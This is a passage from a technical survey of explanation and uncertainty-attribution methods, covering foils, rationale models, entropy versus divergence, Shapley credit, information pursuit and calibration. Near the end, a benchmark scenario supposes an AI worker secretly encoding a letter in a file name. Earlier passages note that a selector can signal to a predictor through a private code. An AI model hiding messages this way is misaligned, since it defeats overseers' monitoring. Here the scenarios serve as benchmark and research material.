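| Contrast with the person's own earlier choice | 43% | 57% |
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 47% | 56% |

People learned significantly more from the contrast with a predicted mistake than from an ordinary explanation, and their accuracy while they had help did not fall significantly. This is the best evidence here that a foil helps people, because it measures what they could do afterwards, not their opinion of the explanation. The evidence that a good foil matters is weaker, since the predicted mistake's six-point advantage over a random exercise had a p-value of 0.09. This may be because even a random exercise was often a reasonable choice.

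Naming the foil didn't help people notice bad advice. When the system was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time, whether they saw an ordinary explanation or one that named a predicted foil. The foil was wrong in those cases too, so people were comparing two poor options. The experiment measured learning only immediately afterwards.

A foil can add to the reader's work. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), people supervising a ship's collision-avoidance system found comparisons with other manoeuvres helpful, but their answers also indicated a higher workload.

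### What a named foil doesn't provide

A default gives every user a starting point without anyone having to ask for it. Without one, somebody has to choose the foil. If the system guesses, it may guess badly, as some language models did in Besch and Gerstenberg's experiment. Asking users also has a drawback. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, people who had to give their own answer first felt less competent and less in control than those who saw a predicted foil.

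Researchers who study language models' errors often have to choose the foil themselves. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) first searches the model's ten most probable next words for one that would have led to a more correct answer. If there is none, it searches the top ten of a stronger model from the same family, and if that fails, it uses a word picked by hand.

The choice of foil can determine what an investigation finds. In Jacovi and colleagues' test, masking names and pronouns lowered "paralegal" by 10.5 percentage points against "attorney", but by only 0.03 points against "surgeon". An auditor who chose "surgeon" would conclude that the model hardly used names and pronouns. Trying every foil avoids this problem, but with 27 professions it requires 26 explanations for each biography.

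A named foil may also be an outcome that the model gave almost no probability. A method can still divide the difference between the two labels' total scores among the words. Suppose a model gives "dentist" a probability of 0.90, "surgeon" 0.0999 and "DJ" 0.0001. The log-odds of "dentist" are 2.2 against "surgeon" and 9.1 against "DJ", so the explanation that uses "DJ", the less relevant foil, has more evidence to display. Showing the foil's probability next to the highlighted words would warn readers when the foil is improbable.

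Even a plausible foil may have played no part in how the system reached its answer. Buçinca and colleagues made their simulated system give some bad recommendations, which they took from the model of ordinary people's choices. The explanations still used the expert's weights, so they justified those recommendations with reasons that hadn't produced them.

When a user names a foil after training, the explanation can describe how the finished model chooses between two outcomes, but the foil did not influence which evidence the model learned to use. The 2018 attack detector's default, by contrast, affected which words its selector learned to highlight.

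## Explaining by confidence instead of by a default

In one sentence of their 2018 paper, Carton and colleagues suggested another way to train a selector for tasks that have no natural default, such as rating beers, but they didn't test it. The default would be the mean and variance of the training data, and the explanation would be the words that "tighten the bounds on the output".

Suppose the beers in the training data have an average rating of 3.5 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them lie between 2.3 and 4.7, and a model given no review should predict that range. Given a review that is positive about a beer's colour and negative about its foam, the model predicts a rating of 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, which narrows the range to between 2.9 and 4.1.

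If the default were just the number 3.5, there would be nothing to explain, because the prediction hasn't moved. But the review has made very good and very bad ratings much less likely. Entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a distribution in bits, captures this change. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a normal distribution with standard deviation σ has an entropy of

H = ½ log₂(2πeσ²)

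Halving σ lowers the entropy by 1 bit, whatever the mean. An explanation could assign half of that reduction to the praise and half to the complaint, even though their effects on the predicted rating cancel out.

To produce such explanations, a model would need to predict a range as well as a rating, and the range would have to be right for every partial review the selector might pass on. It would also need a measure of what each word adds and a rule for when to stop adding words.

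### Training a predictor to output its uncertainty

The 2018 predictor outputs one number and is trained to reduce its squared error. For an attack detector, that number can be a probability p, which determines the whole distribution of the yes-or-no label, including its variance, p(1 − p). For a beer rating, the number is only a best guess, and training on squared error doesn't teach the predictor to estimate how far off that guess might be.

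Language models can now produce whole distributions from text. In *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025) gave Mistral-7B, a fairly small language model, several outputs that each predict a different quantile, the value below which a given share of prices should fall. On three sets of price data, this model predicted prices and described uncertainty better than traditional approaches. *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (2026) extends the approach to Airbnb listings and online questions and answers. Either kind of output could replace the single number, though neither model is a rationale model.

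The predictor also needs a loss that punishes confident mistakes. Otherwise, a selector rewarded for narrow ranges could highlight any word at all while the predictor learned to output a tiny standard deviation. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the usual choice is the log loss, which for an actual rating y is, up to a constant,

loss = ln σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

With μ at 3.5, the two standard deviations in the beer example give these losses:

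| Actual rating | Loss with σ = 0.6 | Loss with σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | −0.51 | −1.20 |
| 4.0 | −0.16 | 0.18 |
| 2.0 | 2.61 | 11.30 |

The narrower prediction has the lower loss only if the actual rating is within 0.41 of 3.5. Highlighting the words about colour and foam would therefore lower the loss only if reviews with such words have ratings close to the prediction.

The proposal is more general than a hand-set default because it does not depend on what the labels mean. It would be worse for personal attacks, where the low default was useful because of what "no attack" means.

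### Why a useful word can loosen the bounds

The phrase "tighten the bounds" suggests crediting each word with the entropy it removes. This works for the beer review but fails badly for attacks. The entropy of a yes-or-no label with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If a word raises the probability of an attack from 0.05 to 0.5, the entropy rises from 0.29 bits to 1 bit. The prediction changes from a fairly confident "harmless" to an even split, so a selector that favors tighter bounds would reject the word, even though a moderator would want to see it.

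An alternative is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new distribution q has moved from an old one p:

D(q ‖ p) = q log₂(q / p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q) / (1 − p))

For the move from 0.05 to 0.5, this gives 0.5 × log₂ 10 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.95), or 1.20 bits. The two measures also disagree about other changes.

| Change in the prediction | Entropy removed (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
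|---|---|---|
| Attack, 0.05 to 0.50 | −0.71 | 1.20 |
| Attack, 0.05 to 0.95 | 0 | 3.82 |
| Attack, 0.05 to 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Beer, mean 3.5, σ from 0.6 to 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Beer, mean from 3.5 to 4.1, σ stays at 0.6 | 0 | 0.72 |

The entropy measure gives a score of zero to an unmistakable insult that raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.95, because the model is as certain as before, though of the opposite answer. It gives a higher score to a polite phrase that lowers the probability from 0.05 to 0.01. Divergence sensibly scores the insult higher than the polite phrase, and it still gives the beer review a positive score for narrowing the range.

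Entropy removed and divergence have the same average over all the texts a model might read, provided that the model's probabilities are right. Suppose 5% of comments are attacks, and 4% of comments contain a word that raises the probability of an attack to 0.50. The probability for the other comments must be about 0.031. The average entropy removed and the average divergence are both 0.054 bits, which is the mutual information between the word and the label. Either measure can therefore be used to choose which words a model should look for, but the choice of measure matters a great deal when explaining a single comment.

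Divergence can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a phrase raised or lowered the rating. If the praise for the beer's colour raised the predicted rating by 0.4 and the complaint about the foam lowered it by 0.4, both would get positive credit. Log-odds show direction for a yes-or-no label, but they have no equivalent for a predicted range that narrows around the same mean. An explanation of a rating would therefore need to give both the shift in the mean and the change in the standard deviation for each phrase.

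Divergence also doesn't add up from word to word. When a probability goes from 0.05 to 0.95 in one step, the divergence is 3.82 bits. If it stops at 0.50 on the way, the two steps have divergences of 1.20 and 0.71 bits, which total half as much. Dividing the credit among words requires a rule that doesn't depend on their order.

### Dividing the credit among features

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) uses Shapley values, which, as in SHAP, average each feature's contribution over every order of adding features. Ordinary SHAP explains only the prediction. The paper gives an example where the outcome follows a normal distribution whose mean is one feature, X, and whose standard deviation is another, Z, both random numbers between 0 and 1. Ordinary SHAP gives X all the credit, although Z determines how much the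 prediction should be trusted.

To give Z some credit, they change the value they assign to a group of features. The table shows three options and the sum of the credits each one gives. The last column applies them to the beer review.

| Worth of a group of features | Sum of all credits | Beer review |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the divergence of the full prediction from the prediction given the group | Divergence of the full prediction from the prior | 0.46 bits |
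| Minus the entropy given the group | Prior entropy minus the entropy of this prediction | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of full predictions for inputs that share the group's values | Entropy of this prediction minus the average entropy of all predictions | 0 bits if σ is always 0.3 |

The prior is the distribution of outcomes before the model sees any features, so the first two options match the 2018 proposal. But Watson and colleagues use the third in their experiments, because the others require the distribution of outcomes given every possible group of features. An ordinary model gives that distribution only for complete inputs, and a 50-word comment has about a million billion groups of words. With the third option, the missing features can be filled in with values from other examples, the model run on the completed inputs, and the entropies averaged.

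That average leaves out some of the uncertainty. Suppose the words "you are a" have two equally likely continuations, one that the model scores at 0.05 and one that it scores at 0.95. Someone who has read only those three words should put the probability of an attack at 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The model's score for each completed comment has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the average is also 0.29 bits. The missing 0.71 bits are the uncertainty that reading the rest of the comment would remove.

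The practical version therefore shows which features made a prediction more or less certain than the model's predictions usually are, whereas Carton and colleagues wanted to show which features narrowed it down from the training data. If every prediction from a beer model has a standard deviation of 0.3, the credits for each review sum to zero, however much the model learned from the text. In the example with X and Z, the practical version gives Z all the credit and X none, which is the opposite of ordinary SHAP's fault.

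The sign is also easy to misread, because a positive credit means that a word made the prediction less certain. Watson and colleagues trace their model's uncertainty about one film review to the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained". That seems right, but they show only two reviews, and they chose both because the model was very uncertain about them.

A stricter test used simulated data in which five features determined the outcome's average and five others determined its variance. The credits for the prediction clustered around zero for features that affected only the variance, as did the credits for the uncertainty for features that affected only the average.

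Watson and colleagues can also separate two sources of uncertainty by comparing several versions of a model. If every version gives a comment a probability of 0.5, the comment is ambiguous. If half the versions give it a probability near 0 and the other half near 1, the training data didn't determine how to classify it. A moderator might want to read the first comment closely, while an engineer might want more training examples like the second.

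### Predictions with several parts

Beer reviewers rate appearance, aroma and taste separately, and a model may predict all three at once. A phrase can then affect how the ratings depend on each other as well as how uncertain each one is. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by applying Watson and colleagues' practical version to three kinds of entropy, which extends it to outputs with several parts in a fixed order.

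Suppose a model predicts a review's appearance rating and then its taste rating, each with a standard deviation of 0.6, and for most reviews treats the two as independent. One review contains the phrase "tastes exactly as good as it looks". The phrase raises the correlation between the two ratings from 0 to 0.8 but leaves each standard deviation at 0.6. For normal distributions, this lowers their joint entropy by −½ log₂(1 − 0.8²), or 0.74 bits.

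| Entropy explained | Credit for the phrase (bits) |
|---|---|
| Appearance alone | 0 |
| Taste alone | 0 |
| Taste, once appearance is known | −0.74 |
| Both together | −0.74 |

Explaining each rating on its own would miss the phrase completely. Koenen and colleagues prove that the credits for the joint prediction equal the sum of the credits for each part given the parts before it. They also define a separate credit, here +0.74, for the link between the parts.

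They tested the method on forecasts rather than text. In simulated data, one feature affected only the correlation between four outputs. It got no credit when they explained each output separately, but it got most of the credit for the correlation. A feature that affected only the mean got no credit anywhere. They also used real data to forecast bike rentals in eight two-hour blocks of a day. On one weekend day, the early-morning temperature made the overall forecast more certain and the blocks more dependent on each other.

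The method requires an accurate estimate of the joint prediction's entropy, which is harder to get as outputs become more complex. Koenen and colleagues compared two ways to estimate the share of credit involving links between parts of an electricity forecast. The two estimates were close for DeepAR, whose forecasts are nearly normally distributed, but far apart for Chronos, a more flexible model, even though the two models were about equally accurate.

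They compare each prediction with the model's average uncertainty, as Watson and colleagues do and for the same practical reason. Measuring from the prior instead requires a model that gives valid predictions for partial inputs, which a rationale model could in principle learn to do.

### Models that come close

No one appears to have published a rationale model trained on the 2018 proposal, but some models share parts of it. According to *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025), current rationale models are generally trained to maximise the mutual information between the rationale and the label. In practice this means minimising log loss, which already favours words that make the predictor confident of the right answer. This goes further than Lei and colleagues' objective, which rewarded accurate point predictions. But minimising log loss doesn't require the predictor to give a correct distribution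 for an empty or partial text, and the selector can still raise the predictor's confidence with a private code.

*An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020) includes a divergence term in its training objective. The term applies to the probability of selecting each sentence, not to the distribution of the label, so it controls the length of the rationale rather than how much the reader learns from it.

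*Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is a closer match from outside the rationale literature. It describes a model that classifies an input through a series of questions about it. For news articles, there are 1,000 possible questions, each about whether a particular word appears. One network, the querier, picks the next question using only the answers so far, and another predicts the topic from those answers. The optimal querier picks the question expected to give the most information about the topic.

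During training, the networks receive answers to random sets of questions of every size. The second network therefore learns to predict from partial information. Because the querier can't see the rest of the article, it can't encode information about it in its choice of question. The training doesn't quite cover predicting with no answers, because the querier always adds a question before the prediction. Even so, on small photographs of ten kinds of object, the model's starting probabilities were almost equal across the ten.

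To compare methods on news articles, Chattopadhyay and colleagues combined accuracy and the number of questions into one score, where higher is better. Their model scored 0.680, while choosing questions at random scored 0.423. Two reinforcement learning methods scored 0.389 and 0.431, about as badly as random choice, perhaps because they trained the classifier together with the question-picker.

This kind of explanation would look odd to a moderator, because a harmless comment would get a list of insults it doesn't contain, one for each question answered "no". The questions also ignore context, so the model couldn't distinguish "jerk" as an insult from "don't jerk me around". Better questions might help. *IP-CRR* (2025) uses the same framework to classify chest radiology reports through interpretable questions and answers.

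Deciding when to stop is difficult. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' model can stop once one label is probable enough. But 88.3% of the comments in the attack data are harmless, so a detector that stopped at 88% confidence would label every comment "no attack" without making any queries. *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (2023) stops when the entropy falls below a chosen level, which can go wrong in the same way.

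For ambiguous tasks, Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead stop when entropy has not fallen by more than a small amount for several questions in a row. Under this rule, finding an insult would count as a wasted question if it raised the probability of an attack from 0.05 to 0.5, because the entropy would rise. *Interpretable by Design* (2022) offers a safer rule, which is to stop when no remaining question is expected to be informative. Expected information is never negative, and a detector that hasn't yet checked for insults still has informative questions left. In a model with a selector, the penalty per word could serve as this kind of stopping rule, because the selector would keep a word only if it lowered the log loss by more than the penalty.

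### Whether the probabilities are good enough

All these measures assume that the model's probabilities are right when it sees only part of a text. The usual standard is calibration, which requires that comments with a predicted probability of 0.3, for example, turn out to be attacks 30% of the time. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, show why calibration on full inputs isn't enough. They measure the value of a set of features by how much it lowers the log loss compared with an input in which every feature is masked or altered. This value splits into three parts:

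value = bias of the empty prediction + information about the label − calibration error

The first part is the divergence of the true base rates from the model's prediction for the empty input. Features receive this credit for correcting a bad starting point. For an attack detector with a base rate of 0.117, a prediction of 0.5 for the empty input would add 0.48 bits of credit, while a prediction of 0.05 would add only 0.05 bits. The result supports the 2018 finding in general terms, but it applies to features chosen in advance, not to a selector whose empty rationale is itself a sign that a comment is harmless.

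Decker and colleagues found that common classifiers for images and tables were badly calibrated when parts of the input were masked or altered. Their remedy, ReCalX, divides the model's logits by a temperature that depends on how much of the input is missing. They fitted the temperatures on 200 examples per dataset, with ten altered versions of each example for every level of missing input. This reduced the calibration errors without changing which label the model ranked highest, and a similar correction worked for numerical predictions on two datasets.

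They also prove a limit on how far poor calibration can distort a single explanation, but the limit is too loose to be useful. At 95% confidence and with no calibration error, it allows an average squared difference of 4.9 between the actual and ideal credits. Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so this average can never exceed 4 anyway.

Temperature scaling can't correct every bad default. With two labels, it divides the log-odds by a positive number, which can't change their sign. If a detector gives a fully masked comment a 0.6 probability of being an attack, the log-odds are +0.41, and no temperature will bring them to −2.02, the log-odds of the base rate. Changing the sign requires adding a constant, like the bias term that Carton and colleagues set by hand.

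Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that masking often pushes predictions towards one label. For example, a classifier of brain scans switched from "tumor" to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. Their method, MCal, corrects this bias by multiplying the model's outputs by a fitted matrix and adding a fitted constant for each label. The matrix and constants are preferably fitted separately for each share of missing input. MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining the whole model. Their tests included two sets of medical questions, given to a language model with up to nine tenths of the words replaced by a filler.

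However, MCal learns to reproduce the model's own answers on full inputs, not the true labels. If the model wrongly flags too many full comments, MCal will carry that error over to the partial ones. For a confidence-based rationale, it would be better to fit the same correction to the true labels and to include the empty text.

Larger language models have similar problems. In *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025) had language models play 20 Questions. The guesser's uncertainty should have fallen as the answers came in, but the entropy of its output probabilities stayed almost flat. In an explanation based on that entropy, the answers would appear to contribute almost nothing.

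They replaced entropy with the size of a prediction set, a list of all the answers whose probability exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on separate data so that, after a given number of questions, the list contains the right answer with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. A shorter list means less uncertainty, even if the model's own probabilities are poor. Using the list's size improved the guesses and shortened the games. This measure suits tasks with many possible answers, but an attack detector has only two labels, so its list could hardly do more than switch between one label and both. For beer ratings, the equivalent would be the width of an interval, which is close to what Carton and colleagues meant by bounds. The guarantee is an average over many games, so for a particular set of replies to the questions, the list could still miss the right answer more often.

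*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that language models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Cutting an easy text down to a short rationale can make it hard for the model, so the errors in its confidence could change as the selector adds words.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a model can be calibrated and still useless for this purpose. A model that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, is perfectly calibrated, but no word in the question ever changes its confidence. They also tested whether extra information affects confidence as it should. They compared a model's confidence on two-step questions with its confidence on the second step after they had supplied the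 answer to the first. Confidence should never be lower when the first answer is supplied, but it was for 31% of questions.

Some of those cases may be due to chance. Matta and colleagues measured confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed with each other. If a model's true confidence were 0.8 both times, the second share would still be lower about 40% of the time. When they used the model's stated confidence instead, only 4.9% of questions broke the rule, but mainly because the stated confidence was almost always near certainty.

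The most direct evidence comes from simulated cases in which researchers know the true probability. For *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built three sets of these cases and described each case in short memos that hide progressively more of the relevant facts. In one set, an AI worker may have written a secret letter into a file name. If the letter in the right position matches the secret one, the probability that the worker put it there deliberately is 0.96. If the memo reveals only four possible secret letters, and one of them is in that position, the probability is 0.87. With eight possible letters, it is 0.76. A model that handles partial texts well should follow these probabilities.

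Dai and colleagues measured how far the probabilities given by 16 current models diverged from the true ones, and no model was best on all three sets. On memos about whether a conference would accept a paper, GPT-5.6 Luna's average error rose from 0.29 bits with no examples to 0.59 bits with 50. With the same increase in examples, the error of Jev, a model designed to output probabilities, fell from 0.36 to 0.29 bits. These errors are about as large as the gains that a confidence-based explanation would have to measure, such as the 0.46 bits of divergence for the beer review.

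Checking calibration at every stage would also take a lot of data. When Dai and colleagues applied a standard test for errors within subgroups in two of the three sets, even the true probabilities appeared miscalibrated at every sample size they tried. A rationale model would need such checks for texts with one word revealed, five words revealed and so on, which leaves fewer examples for each.

ProbabilityBench could still be a good way to test the 2018 proposal. It supplies the true probability for each version of a memo, so researchers could compare the number of bits a model assigns to a sentence with the correct number.
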